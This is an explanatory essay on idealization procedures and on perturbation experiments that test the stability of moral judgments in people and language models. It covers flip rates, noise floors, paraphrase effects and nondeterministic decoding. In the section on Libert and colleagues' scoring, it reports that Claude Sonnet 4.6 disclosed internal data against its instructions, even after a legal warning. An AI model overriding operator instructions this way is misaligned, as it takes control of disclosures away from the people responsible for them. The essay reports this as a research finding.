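# Which changes count as slight in experiments on moral deliberation

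## What idealization procedures and perturbation experiments are

An idealization procedure starts from the values a person, group or AI model holds now and specifies how to work out the values they would hold with better information and more reflection. Philosophers use such procedures to distinguish what a person has reason to want from what they happen to want today. In a perturbation experiment, a researcher makes a slight change at the start of a deliberation, runs it again and checks whether the conclusion changes. Psychologists have long run such experiments with people. More recently, researchers have run them with large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which can judge the same dilemma thousands of times with no memory of earlier attempts.

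### Values after reflection

Idealizing subjectivism is the theory that relies most heavily on idealization. It holds that something is valuable for a person if, and because, that person would have a certain attitude towards it, such as wanting or endorsing it, after going through some idealization procedure. On this view, the idealized attitude makes the thing valuable for that person, rather than being evidence of a value it has independently.

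The view is appealing partly because it allows for people's attitudes to be mistaken. A man might dote on his new puppy and want it to be happy, not knowing that it is a robot with no inner life. His attitude rests on a factual error, and he would stop caring about the puppy in that way if he knew the truth.

Suppose someone believes that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is fine to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that the two cases do not differ in any morally relevant way. These beliefs are inconsistent, so the person must drop one. On the idealizing view, the right one to drop is the one they would drop after thinking it through.

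The second case is harder than it looks because no missing fact will settle it. The answer depends on how the person's thinking goes, and an idealizing subjectivist has no independent moral truth to check the result against. Even people drawn to the view therefore take seriously the worry that the same person might reach a different conclusion, and be quite content with how they reached it, if the weather, their breakfast or the order in which they read the same books had been different. How often this happens is at least partly an empirical question. Whether any one procedure should be privileged is a separate dispute.

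### The procedure as a function

It helps to write the procedure down as a function:

$$E = F(v, f, o, w, r)$$

Here $E$ is the endpoint, the verdict or set of values that one run of deliberation ends with. The inputs are the starting values $v$, the facts $f$, the order $o$ in which the considerations arrive, the wording $w$ of the question, and the random draws $r$. In a language model, these are actual random draws, since the software picks each next word partly by chance. For a person, $r$ represents incidental influences such as breakfast and the weather.

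A perturbation is a deliberate change to one of these arguments while the others stay put. The procedure is invariant under a reordering, for example, when $F(v, f, o, w, r) = F(v, f, o', w, r)$. Over many cases the usual summary is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the original and the perturbed version end in different verdicts:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{number of cases with } E' \neq E}{\text{number of cases}}$$

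Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) ran a perturbation experiment in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, using 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Four language models sorted each post into one of five verdicts, such as "self at fault" or "no one at fault". Each model judged the original post three times, and its most common answer became the reference verdict. An altered version of the post counts as a flip if its verdict differs from the reference. The repeat runs matter because $r$ can vary even when the input is identical. Interpreting a flip rate therefore requires knowing the noise floor, the rate at which verdicts differ between runs on the same input.

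Flip rates are also coarse. If a model picks one option in 95% of runs before a change and 55% after it, its most common verdict stays the same, so no flip is recorded despite the large drop. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, avoid this by running each version of a text 100 times and comparing how often the model takes a given action.

### A running example

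In an invented dilemma, a father learns that he has a serious heart condition. He tells his daughter and asks her to keep it from her brother. The deliberation opens with the question "Should the daughter keep the diagnosis to herself?" and then presents two considerations. The first is that the news concerns the father's own health and he shared it in confidence. The second is that the brother lives abroad and would want to visit while his father is still well. The endpoint is either that she should keep quiet or that she should tell her brother.

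| Kind of change | Argument | Perturbed version |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | $r$ | The same text, run again with fresh random draws |
| Order | $o$ | The brother's wish to visit comes first, the father's confidence second |
| Wording | $w$ | "Should the daughter hide the diagnosis from her brother?" |
| Persona or background | $v$ | The instructions begin "You are a hospital doctor" |
| Small fact | $f$ | The father has a serious *hereditary* heart condition |

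The persona row fits the notation least well. Telling a model to reason as a doctor changes the values and habits it starts from, which is why the row is under $v$. But a doctor also knows about heart conditions, so the persona may also supply some of $f$.

### Slight in size and slight in relevance

All the changes in the table are slight, but "slight" has two meanings here, and conflating them causes much confusion. A change is slight in size when it is small by some measure, such as the number of words edited. It is slight in relevance when it gives no reason to reach a different endpoint, even if it looks large on the page.

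Adding one word can change what the daughter has reason to do. A "not" in "the father wants his son to know" reverses the case, and the word "hereditary" may mean that her brother should see a cardiologist. Retelling the whole story with every fact intact gives her no new reason to do anything, even if almost every phrase changes.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's materials contain both kinds of mismatch. One edit adds a short confession along the lines of "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way". The addition is tiny, but a pattern of bad behaviour could well bear on who is to blame. Another edit retells the entire post in the third person, which changes nearly every sentence but leaves the conflict as it was. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva therefore expect verdicts to stay the same only when an edit preserves the dilemma. When an edit adds to the dilemma, they allow that a changed verdict may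 reflect a reasonable response to evidence or susceptibility to rhetoric, and their design cannot fully separate the two.

Large changes in wording can greatly affect how current models respond, even when the changes are morally irrelevant. Libert and colleagues wrote five full paraphrases of each of three workplace dilemmas, keeping every morally relevant feature and every number the same. For one of the nine models they tested, the rate of taking the action in question differed by 99 percentage points between paraphrases of the same case at the same stakes. For eight of the nine, the rate differed by more than 50 points in at least one such comparison.

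A program can measure the size of a change, but deciding whether the change is relevant takes a moral judgment, which researchers have mostly asked people to make. Two reviewers read 100 of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's altered posts and agreed that the core conflict survived in all of them. This is somewhat reassuring, but *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), a study that put morally irrelevant material in front of models, describes moral irrelevance as "highly subjective and contextual", even though its distractors had been manually reviewed. An experimenter who calls a change irrelevant has already taken a position on what the dilemma is about. In the running example, the fact that the brother lives abroad seems irrelevant to someone who thinks the father's wish settles everything, but central to someone who thinks the brother is owed a chance to visit.

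Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* that a stress test also needs perturbations that could plausibly have changed the answer. If the added noise was too weak to change anyone's answer, a stable result is little evidence that the answer is robust.

### Why invariance alone is no virtue

A deliberator that answered every question about family secrets with "keep it" would give the same answer if we reordered the considerations, reworded the question, or ran it fifty times. It would pass every invariance test because it ignores the input.

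Kilov and colleagues raise this objection against their own method. They gave eight models 1,000 short moral cases, each with and without irrelevant details, asked for a list of the morally relevant features each time, and measured how similar in meaning the two lists were. They write that invariance is "necessary but not sufficient" for moral sensitivity, since a model that returned the same generic list for every case would get a perfect score.

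Their design has more protection against this than they take credit for, I think it is fair to say on their numbers.

For each model they also measured how similar its answers were across pairs of unrelated cases, and used that similarity as a baseline. A model that always gave the same stock list would score as high on unrelated cases as on cluttered ones, so it could never beat its baseline. The eight models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86 against baselines of 0.57 to 0.69, which suggests that their lists did vary with the case. The check is crude, because it can show that a model's answers differ between a betrayal and a theft, but not that they respond to the word "hereditary".

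An invariance test needs to be paired with a test of responsiveness, which checks whether the endpoint changes in the right direction when a morally relevant feature changes. In the running example, suppose the father phones his daughter and says that he has changed his mind and would like his son to know. If the verdict is still "keep it", the fact that he had spoken in confidence played no part in the deliberation. Ideally the two tests use edits of similar size, so that a deliberator cannot pass both by reacting to how much of the text has changed.

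Libert and colleagues build such a pair into their scoring. Each model gets four marks per dilemma, all with a maximum of 1:

- stability $S$, for giving the same verdicts across paraphrases
- monotonicity $M$, for not swinging back and forth as the stakes rise
- decisiveness $D$, for staying away from coin-flip verdicts
- "Pareto viability" $P$, for getting the answer right once extra context has settled the matter, so that everyone involved wants the same option and the relevant authority permits it

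The settled cases are split equally between the two sides, and $P = 2c - 1$, where $c$ is the share the model gets right. The overall score is the geometric mean of the four marks, with a negative $P$ counted as zero.

A model that always acts, whatever the text, gets $S = M = D = 1$, so its overall score would be perfect without the fourth mark, $P$. But it is right in exactly half of the settled cases, so $c = 1/2$, $P = 0$ and the overall score is zero.

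Real models come close to this. In one of the dilemmas, a customer of a financial service asks how the company handles personal data, and the model has instructions to send people to the online policy instead of answering. Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the AI company Anthropic, disclosed the details almost every time, however sensitive the data. In some runs it did so even after the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had said they would rather read the policy online. Its $P$ was 0.43, meaning it got about 72% of the settled cases right. Yet its overall score of 0.81 was the highest of the nine models on that dilemma, because taking a fourth root reduces the effect of one low mark. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed in the opposite way, with a perfect $P$ on the same dilemma but low marks for the other three measures. It followed the context whenever that settled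 the question but was otherwise erratic.

### Single verdicts and long reflection

Philosophers describe idealization as a long process in which people gather information, argue, and revise their views repeatedly. Most existing experiments perturb something much shorter, a single judgment or a brief exchange.

*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Fixed sets of cases were used in 66 of them, and interactive scenarios in only two. All but one looked at verdicts. Just three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information before judging, which the survey attributes to setups that give the model one turn to respond to a fixed scenario.

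*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) goes a little further by having pairs of models debate 1,000 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum until they agreed or had completed four rounds. When both models answered at the same time, more than half of the debates ended in the first round. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet abandoned its first verdict in 28.2% of dilemmas, while GPT-4.1 abandoned its own in 3.1%. How well a first verdict predicts the final one can therefore differ considerably between models, even within four rounds. Over hundreds of steps, the effect of a small early change might fade or grow, and experiments that collect only one verdict cannot show which.

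The closest experiment to a long run is Stroganov's *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), in which six models repeatedly rewrote their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. Each model began with an empty prompt, tested its drafts in trial conversations, and could declare itself finished at any point. Across 54 runs, a core of stated values (honesty, clarity, curiosity) kept reappearing and stayed stable, even in one run with 101 rewrites. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes that long reflection settles down. But the study measured the content of the prompts, not the models' behavior, and it gave the models no dilemma to resolve or set of considerations to reorder.

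The same runs show a difficulty with the word "endpoint". Both Claude models that Stroganov tested reported being finished in every run, and Claude Opus 4.5 usually did so within a few rewrites. GPT-4o did so in only 11% of its runs and otherwise kept elaborating until it reached the limit. For a deliberator like that, the endpoint is wherever the experimenter stops the run, so the stopping time is another variable to perturb.

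## What an idealization procedure should ignore, on three views of its purpose

Whether the order of considerations, the stopping time or the word "hide" should affect the endpoint depends on what the procedure is for. On the evidence view, the endpoint is evidence about a moral truth independent of what anyone thinks. On the constitutive view, which idealizing subjectivists hold, the endpoint makes things valuable for the person, so there is no further truth it could be evidence of. On the decision-rule view, which comes mostly from writing about advanced AI, the procedure is a way of deciding what to do while people disagree and some questions may have no determinate answer.

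### The evidence view

Suppose it is either true or false that the daughter should tell her brother about their father's heart condition, and that her own opinion has no bearing on which. Her deliberation is then a kind of measuring instrument, and its reading should depend only on the thing it measures. In the notation $E = F(v, f, o, w, r)$, a perfect procedure would reduce to

$$E = G(f)$$

where $f$ includes every morally relevant fact, among them what the father asked for and how the brother would take the news. The order, the wording and the random draws drop out. So do the starting values $v$, which is a demanding result: given enough time and information, a doctor and a monk should end up agreeing.

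When something other than the facts does shape a belief, critics have a standard argument against it. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets it out in three lines:

- Causal premise: some factor X explains why a person believes that p.
- Epistemic premise: X is an "off-track" process, meaning one that does not track the truth.
- Conclusion: the person's belief that p is unjustified.

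The simplest case is someone who decides what to believe by flipping a coin. Once she realizes how she formed the belief, she should give it up. It could still be true, since learning its origin removes her support for it without giving her a reason to think it false.

The causal premise is harder to satisfy than it looks. Kahane observes that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been more musical, but this does nothing to discredit relativity. Every belief has off-track factors in its history. The argument works only if X leaves no room for a process that does track the truth. Suppose the daughter hears first about her father's confidence, wonders what he is afraid of, asks him, and learns something that settles the matter. The order helped cause her conclusion without undermining it. It would undermine her conclusion if she weighed the same two considerations in either order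 and simply sided with whichever came first. An experimenter who records only verdicts cannot distinguish these two cases.

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong built a more specific argument on experiments with people. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, lays it out in steps, which come to this:

1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances where those intuitions are unreliable, and ought to know it, the intuitions are unjustified without independent support.
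2. Where framing effects occur, meaning that a mere change of presentation alters people's intuitions, those intuitions are unreliable.
3. Framing effects on moral intuitions are widespread.
4. People ought to be aware of this.
5. So a great many moral intuitions are unjustified unless something else supports them.

The second step rests on consistency. Someone who judges an act wrong is committed to the same judgment when a narrator with a Scottish accent describes it, because the accent has nothing to do with whether the act is wrong. Demaree-Cotton treats a change from "save five" to "kill one" the same way, provided both descriptions convey the same information. If the verdict changes, at least one of the two verdicts must be mistaken, so an experimenter can detect error without knowing the right answer.

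The flip rate even gives a minimum for how much error there is. With two possible verdicts, every flip contains exactly one wrong answer, so for a flip rate $q$, averaging over the original and altered versions,

$$\text{error rate} \geq \frac{q}{2}$$

A flip rate of 40% means that at least 20% of the verdicts are wrong. The same reasoning applies to reruns of an identical text, so on the evidence view a high noise floor is already a sign of unreliability. But this lower bound leaves out any errors in the cases that did not flip, so a deliberator that always gives the same answer gets a bound of zero however often it is wrong.

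Sinnott-Armstrong suggests that a 45% chance of error is enough to defeat justification. The bound alone reaches that level only at a flip rate of 90%, though errors among the stable cases could make the true error rate much higher. Demaree-Cotton therefore amends the second step. She argues that a critic must show both that a framing effect exists and that the framing is likely enough to have determined the verdict. Whether real framing effects are that strong is disputed.

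This assumes that someone can tell which differences are irrelevant. If judgments of relevance are as unstable as verdicts, the evidence view has no reliable way to decide what to ignore. Andow (2017), in *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?*, tested the stability of such judgments with trolley cases, in which a person can save five people from a runaway trolley, but a bystander will die as a result. He asked whether the bystander's death counted against the act and whether saving the five counted in its favour, rather than whether the act was permissible. Among 199 participants, describing the person acting as "Abigail" or "you" made no detectable difference to the answers.

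That partly supports the evidence view, but about a quarter of the participants did not agree that causing an innocent bystander's death counted against the act at all. In a second experiment, 204 people judged two versions of the case, one with a button and one with a push by hand. A fifth of them gave inconsistent answers about whether saving five lives counted in favour of the act, though some may have misread an odd question. Andow concludes only that anyone who thinks judgments of relevance are badly sensitive to framing now has to show it.

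The argument from off-track influence may also prove too much. Darwin remarked that if humans had evolved to live like hive bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. If natural selection does not track moral truth, and it shaped most of what people care about, then nearly every starting value is off track, and a procedure that discounted them all would have nothing to start from. The philosopher Sharon Street takes this as a reason to reject moral truths that are independent of anyone's attitudes. Kahane adds that debunking arguments presuppose such truths. Someone who denies that such truths exist need not worry about the epistemic premise, because on her view there are none for her deliberation to fail to track.

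### The constitutive view

On the constitutive view, the ideal is $E = G(v, f)$. The endpoint $E$ should vary with the starting values $v$, since those are what the procedure idealizes. If a procedure brought a monk and a gambler to the same way of life, we would have reason to suspect that it had replaced their values instead of working them out. The view is attractive partly because it keeps what is good for people connected to what can motivate them.

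This formula also leaves out order, wording and random draws. An evidence theorist ignores them because they are uncorrelated with the truth, but that reason doesn't apply on this view, because the procedure itself makes moral claims true.

David Enoch exploits this opening in his 2005 paper "Why Idealize?", where he compares idealizing a person to servicing a watch. It makes sense to replace the battery before checking the time because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch determined the time, its reading would be correct even with a flat battery. Enoch asks why, if a person's attitudes determine what is good for them, we should correct those attitudes first. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes the resulting dilemma. Subjectivists who rely on actual desires have a clear reason to do so but get absurd results, because people can desperately want marriages that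 will make them miserable. Those who idealize get better results, but apparently only because idealized desires track independent facts about value more accurately. Enoch allows that theorists can escape the objection if they openly propose to revise the ordinary notion of value.

The challenge applies to each invariance separately. Suppose the daughter says "tell him" before lunch and "keep it" afterwards. A constitutive theorist who calls her hunger a bias needs a reason other than that it leads her away from the right answer.

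Sobel's rationale for idealizing is that many desires are for an option as the person falsely imagines it. A woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, for example, wants the marriage she pictures. An accurate picture would make her desire more truly a desire for the marriage itself. The idealization tracks facts that exist independently of it, but these are plain facts about what an option would be like, and her desires still determine what that option is worth to her.

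His illustration is a test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers have the person cleanse their palate between flavours, keep them about equally hungry for each one, and vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste does not always spoil the same flavour. The testers can do all this without knowing which flavour is really the best.

It follows that several kinds of change should not affect the procedure's result. If the word "hide" makes the daughter imagine deception where there is only discretion, her verdict rests on a false picture, and the procedure should correct it. If hearing about the brother last makes his situation unnaturally vivid, the problem is the same as in the toothpaste example.

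But the rationale covers only differences that arise from misunderstanding. A person might picture the brother's grief accurately in two runs and still weigh it differently against the father's wish. The effects of order can also be hard to correct. Sobel had earlier pointed out that someone who has already had many kisses cannot find out what one of them would have been like as a first kiss. Shuffling the order does not help, because each experience changes the person who judges the next. Enoch continued his criticism in a rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

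### Choosing the procedure

A constitutive theorist must still say which procedure counts. One option is to fix it without consulting the person's attitudes, and the most plausible candidate is full information, since someone who knows everything has no facts left to learn. The procedure must then respond to facts, but the order in which a person learns them can still affect the result, even though every run ends with the same information. Two versions of the same person could learn everything there is to know, one reading the Stoics before she met her libertarian friends and the other afterwards, and finish with different values. Both sets of values would meet the standard of full information. This is unsurprising if facts alone never settle what to want for its own sake. Partial knowledge does not tell the daughter how to weigh her father's confidence against her brother's wish to visit,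 and it is hard to see why complete knowledge would.

Theorists can narrow the range of idealization procedures by requiring empathy, calm or freedom from bias. But preferring calm deliberation to heated deliberation already expresses a value, and "bias" is difficult to define without an independent truth.

One test, whether an influence would have worked whatever its content, seems to avoid such choices. If an orator could have talked the daughter into either answer with equal ease, his success looks illegitimate. An experimenter can run a version of this test by swapping the order of the two considerations. If the one in first place wins both times, the effect comes from its position. In Kahane's example, a doting mother would admire her son's conduct whether he did one thing or its opposite, so her admiration fails the same test.

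The test is both too strict and too lenient. Most people who love the town and family they grew up with would have loved others as much, so these attachments fail the test, yet few people regard them as brainwashing. A novel with no falsehoods or bad logic that reliably turned altruists into egoists would pass, because it works through its content. An altruist who hears about the novel's effects may call it brainwashing, but she will call it insight once she has read it. Another problem is explaining why the test should matter. An evidence theorist can say that an influence indifferent to content cannot track the truth, but a constitutive theorist cannot say this and needs another objection.

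On another view, the procedure should ignore whatever the person wants it to ignore, so her actual attitudes determine which changes should not affect the result. If the daughter regards the order in which she heard things as an accident, order should not count, but perhaps it should if she trusts first reactions.

People often have conflicting preferences about which procedure to use, and telling them to resolve the conflict in the best way is like telling a group that cannot agree on a voting system to choose one using the best voting system. A person's preferences about procedure might also shift with the weather or her breakfast, in which case the perturbation test would have to be applied to those preferences too. Relying on people's actual attitudes also puts these preferences beyond criticism. Some people would choose a procedure that ends inquiry early and locks in what they already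 believe, and its results would be almost perfectly invariant for that bad reason.

Defining the right procedure as the one the daughter would choose if she were idealized requires a separate account of how to idealize her. If she is to be idealized in the way she would choose if she were idealized, the definition is circular. A weaker requirement is self-ratification, under which a procedure counts if the person who comes out of it endorses having gone through it. This is too easy to meet. A competent brainwasher could turn the daughter into someone who cares only about making paperclips, and she would endorse the process because it led her to devote herself to paperclips. Two runs can also end in opposite places, with the person who comes out of each approving of the path she took. For the same reason, a model's report that it has finished revising its values, of the kind Stroganov collected,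 is weak evidence.

Adding supervisors does not obviously help. A procedure could require ten copies of the daughter to think about every step for a thousand years before approving it, but it could equally require a hundred copies, a million years, or a second committee to check the first. Any choice among these looks arbitrary, and a different choice might lead to a different endpoint.

A constitutive theorist can still insist that the endpoint respond to the facts and not depend on a mistaken understanding of the options, but these are fairly modest requirements. Any further invariance depends on a choice about which procedure to trust, and the person may simply have to make that choice.

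### The decision-rule view

Sometimes people have to act before any of this is settled. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, asks what a superintelligent AI should be built to do, if anyone can build one safely. His answer is that it should begin by working out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", and had grown further together. This is an idealization procedure for a whole species, and he does not expect it to return a single answer. He describes its output with three quantities, which he calls ad hoc:

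- Spread is unpredictability in the endpoint. Someone might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on events that nobody can foresee or compute.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. Someone would refuse the banana if offered it and complain if not.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the endpoint to the person as they are now.

Reruns and perturbations can estimate spread, but they can miss muddle entirely. If the daughter would bitterly regret keeping quiet and would regret telling her brother just as much, every run could produce that same finding, and the flip rate would be zero.

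Where the spread is large, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open and wait for people to decide. He also thinks it needs stronger grounds to do something than to prevent it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves will prize cheesecake for reasons nobody today could follow. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a decent reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If spread and muddle grow too large, the AI should set the problem aside and call a programmer, or shut down in an orderly way, rather than guess. He accepts "humanity wants nothing coherent" as a possible answer, and considers it a serious mistake to force a confident one in its place. Partway through the essay, he moves the rules about how much agreement an action needs out of the starting design and treats them as details that humanity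 might settle later, so they are better read as illustrations than as a specification.

He doesn't mind if small causes have large effects. The random seeds in the AI's program or a bird chirping outside the programmers' window might change the fate of the species. If several endpoints are self-consistent and each is satisfactory by its own standard, he is content with any of them as long as the result is a good place to live. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, keeps the central restriction that the AI acts only to the extent that most people, once extrapolated, would predictably want the same things. For example, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips but agree on much less else.

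The same approach works on a small scale. Suppose an experimenter runs the daughter's dilemma 100 times, varying the seed, order and wording. Sixty runs end with "keep quiet" and forty with "tell him", but 95 also include the recommendation that she first ask her father to tell his son himself. Reporting "keep quiet" as the answer would misdescribe the result. She can follow the recommendation that nearly all the runs share and still choose later whether to keep quiet or tell the son.

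This kind of partial agreement may be common even when full convergence is not. A person's possible idealized selves could disagree about a great deal, but few of them would probably devote themselves to eating bricks or stockpiling helium. Similarly, people who cannot agree on a voting system can all reject one under which everybody loses.

Individual endpoints may therefore vary with seed, order and wording, but the reported spread, and the action based on it, should not change much when someone draws a fresh sample of runs. The experimenter has to vary the wording, because a sample that holds it fixed leaves out all the variation it causes. Some models moved so far between Libert and colleagues' paraphrases that anyone who had used only one could have reported near-unanimity where there was none. The sample should not include runs that change the facts, since making the heart condition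 hereditary changes the question.

Pooling can also hide the kind of variation. A 60–40 split could mean that each person's endpoint is close to a coin toss, or that 60% of people are firmly on one side and 40% on the other. For Yudkowsky, the first case is spread and the second is a conflict between people, and waiting for individuals to make up their minds helps only with spread.

Experimenters may be tempted to keep adjusting the procedure until the runs agree. Yudkowsky permits a little of this, such as trying a second order of evaluation when the first gives nothing coherent, but he wants the search to be small and allows the programmers about three attempts at the whole design. If someone tried fifty prompts and published the one with the tightest spread, the agreement would reflect how many prompts they had tried.

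The main weakness of the decision-rule view is that runs can agree because they share a flaw. A hundred runs of one model all come from the same training, so the spread of their results can't reveal a mistake they all make. Deferring to the procedure is also risky for someone with settled convictions, who could give up a commitment they would have fought for in exchange for the output of a procedure they had no special reason to trust. Someone unsure what they value may risk almost nothing, because they gain by following reflection if it converges, and if it doesn't, every outcome may be about as good to them as any other.

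### When two runs disagree

Suppose two runs have the same facts and differ by one word in the opening question, but one ends with "keep quiet" and the other with "tell him". On the evidence view, at least one verdict is wrong, even if nobody can tell which, and the daughter has reason to keep investigating. A constitutive theorist would first ask whether either run relied on a false picture of the situation. If neither did, there may be no fact about which verdict is truly hers, and further runs would only measure the split between the verdicts more precisely.

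On the decision-rule view, disagreement between the runs can leave her free to take either option, as long as the runs do not all rule it out. She need not claim to have discovered that the option she takes is the right one. A flip rate of 40% could then be a rough measure of how often the procedure leaves the decision to her, whereas on the evidence view it meant that at least a fifth of the verdicts were wrong.

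## Random seeds: repeating the same deliberation

An experimenter can run the daughter's dilemma twice with the same facts, wording and order of considerations, so that only the random draws $r$ differ. If one run ends with "keep quiet" and the other with "tell him", the difference comes from the draws. How often this happens also matters when testing any other kind of perturbation, because rewording the question and running it again, for example, usually changes the draws as well.

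### How a model picks each word

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give it as

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature. Suppose the model has written "The daughter should" and only two tokens are in play, "keep" with a score of 2 and "tell" with a score of 1. At $T = 1$ their probabilities are 73% and 27%. Halving the temperature makes them 88% and 12%, and doubling it makes them 62% and 38%. Since nobody can divide by zero, most software treats a temperature of zero as an instruction to take the highest-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

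At higher temperatures, the software draws a number between 0 and 1. In the example at $T = 1$, a number below 0.73 gives "keep" and a higher one gives "tell". The numbers come from a fixed calculation that turns a starting number, the seed, into a random-looking sequence. The same seed gives the same sequence, and so the same text if everything else is equal.

The chosen token then becomes part of the text the model uses to score the next one, so a single different draw near the start can change the course of the whole argument. A run that happens to open with the father's trust may never mention the brother's wish to visit.

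### Why temperature zero is not enough

Greedy decoding makes no random draws, but its output can vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a model given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they split between two birthplaces for Feynman, with 992 giving "Queens, New York" and eight giving "New York City".

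The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server handles many users' requests together, and the order of the additions depends partly on how many there are. The number of requests can therefore alter the scores slightly, enough to change which token scores highest when two are nearly tied.

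Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example in which the most probable next word changed between runs. In one run "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, while in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. They tested four fairly small models on maths and programming problems, using greedy decoding and 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. For one model that reasons at length before answering, accuracy on a set of competition maths problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. Storing numbers in 32 bits instead of 16 removed nearly all of this variation. The experiment didn't include moral dilemmas, but rounding errors could affect a long deliberation about a close case in the same way.

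Engineers can also remove the variation at its source, so whether a model's verdict varies between reruns is now largely up to whoever runs it. When Thinking Machines Lab kept the order of the additions the same for every batch size, all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a separate speed test, this change lengthened a job from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes similar work on SGLang, an open-source program for running models.

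### Asking people again

Nobody can return a person to exactly the state she was in before answering, so the human version of a rerun is to ask her again later. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people, nearly all British, about six dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five. Participants rated each act from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"), then rated it again 6–8 days later. Only the characters' names had changed, to make the stories harder to recognize.

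On average, 49% of participants gave a dilemma a different rating the second time, and 14% crossed the midpoint, reversing their verdict. Reversals ranged from 8% for a surgeon who could kill one patient for his organs to 20% for a visitor who could divert poisonous gas from five workers to one. The average reversal was 3.6 points, a large shift on a seven-point scale. When 241 of the participants returned after another week, 12% reversed again on the average dilemma. Still, 46% had not reversed on any of the six dilemmas between the first two rounds.

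Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found little sign that people reversed their judgments because they had thought again and found better reasons. Reversals of that kind would be no cause for concern. People who reported changing their minds after thought or discussion accounted for under a fifth of the reversals, and those who had reversed once were more likely to do so again. Chance would also produce repeat reversals like these if some people find a case close and others don't. But Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, a thesis using the same data, concedes that such tests cannot rule out reasoned change, since people might have reflected further and changed back.

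Sacrificial dilemmas are far-fetched, so Rehren also reanalysed another team's data on general moral statements, such as that hurting a defenceless animal is among the worst things a person can do. Depending on the topic, 13–20% of answers reversed over two and a half years, and 10–15% over the following year. These rates are close to those for a gap of one week, which suggests that much of the variation occurs from one occasion to the next rather than building up slowly.

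In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues studied people's choices about which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Six of the 60 choices came up twice in every session, and 404 people completed at least three sessions. On average they departed from their own usual answer 6–20% of the time, and more often when some details favored one patient and some favored the other. The researchers shuffled the order of those details and swapped the patients between left and right, so the figures may include some order effects as well as noise. The design resembles that of *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), which followed smaller groups for up to ten sessions over two weeks.

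### Reading other results against the noise floor

Suppose a model ends with "keep quiet" in 90% of runs. Two single runs disagree if the first says "keep quiet" and the second "tell him", or the other way round:

$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$$

If an experimenter rewords the question and the share stays at exactly 90%, running each version once on many cases like this one will give a flip rate of 18%, even though the rewording had no effect. Taking the most common answer of three runs as the reference lowers this to about 12%. The problem arises in practice, since the models in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment disagreed with themselves 4–13% of the time. Psychologists face it too. If they show people one wording this week and another the next, 14% of answers may reverse without the wording having any effect.

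It is tempting to subtract the noise floor and call the remainder the effect, but this can go badly wrong. If the rewording lowers the share from 90% to 70%, one run of each version will disagree 34% of the time. For any two shares $p$ and $q$ of a two-way verdict,

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) = \frac{2p(1-p) + 2q(1-q)}{2} + (p-q)^2$$

The fraction on the right is the average of the two versions' noise floors, here 18% and 42%, so it equals 30%. The shift of 20 points adds only $0.2^2$, or four points. If the rewording instead raises the share from 70% to 90%, the flip rate is again 34%, which is lower than the original version's floor of 42%, so an experimenter who compared those two figures would wrongly conclude that the rewording had no effect.

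The remedy is to compare shares over many runs, as Libert and colleagues did. With 100 runs of each version and a true share near 90%, chance will rarely produce a gap of more than about eight points, so a drop of 20 would stand out. It also helps to estimate the floor for each case. An average floor of 18% might mean that every case has a 90% share, or that 36% of cases split evenly between verdicts and the rest never vary. In the second situation, a flip in one of the steady cases would be good evidence of an effect, even if the average floor is high.

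### Should every run agree?

Changing the seed from 41 to 42 gives the daughter no new reason to tell her brother. The order of the options can affect how well she understands them, and the wording can hint at the facts, but the seed does neither. The case for invariance therefore seems stronger for seeds than for any other kind of perturbation.

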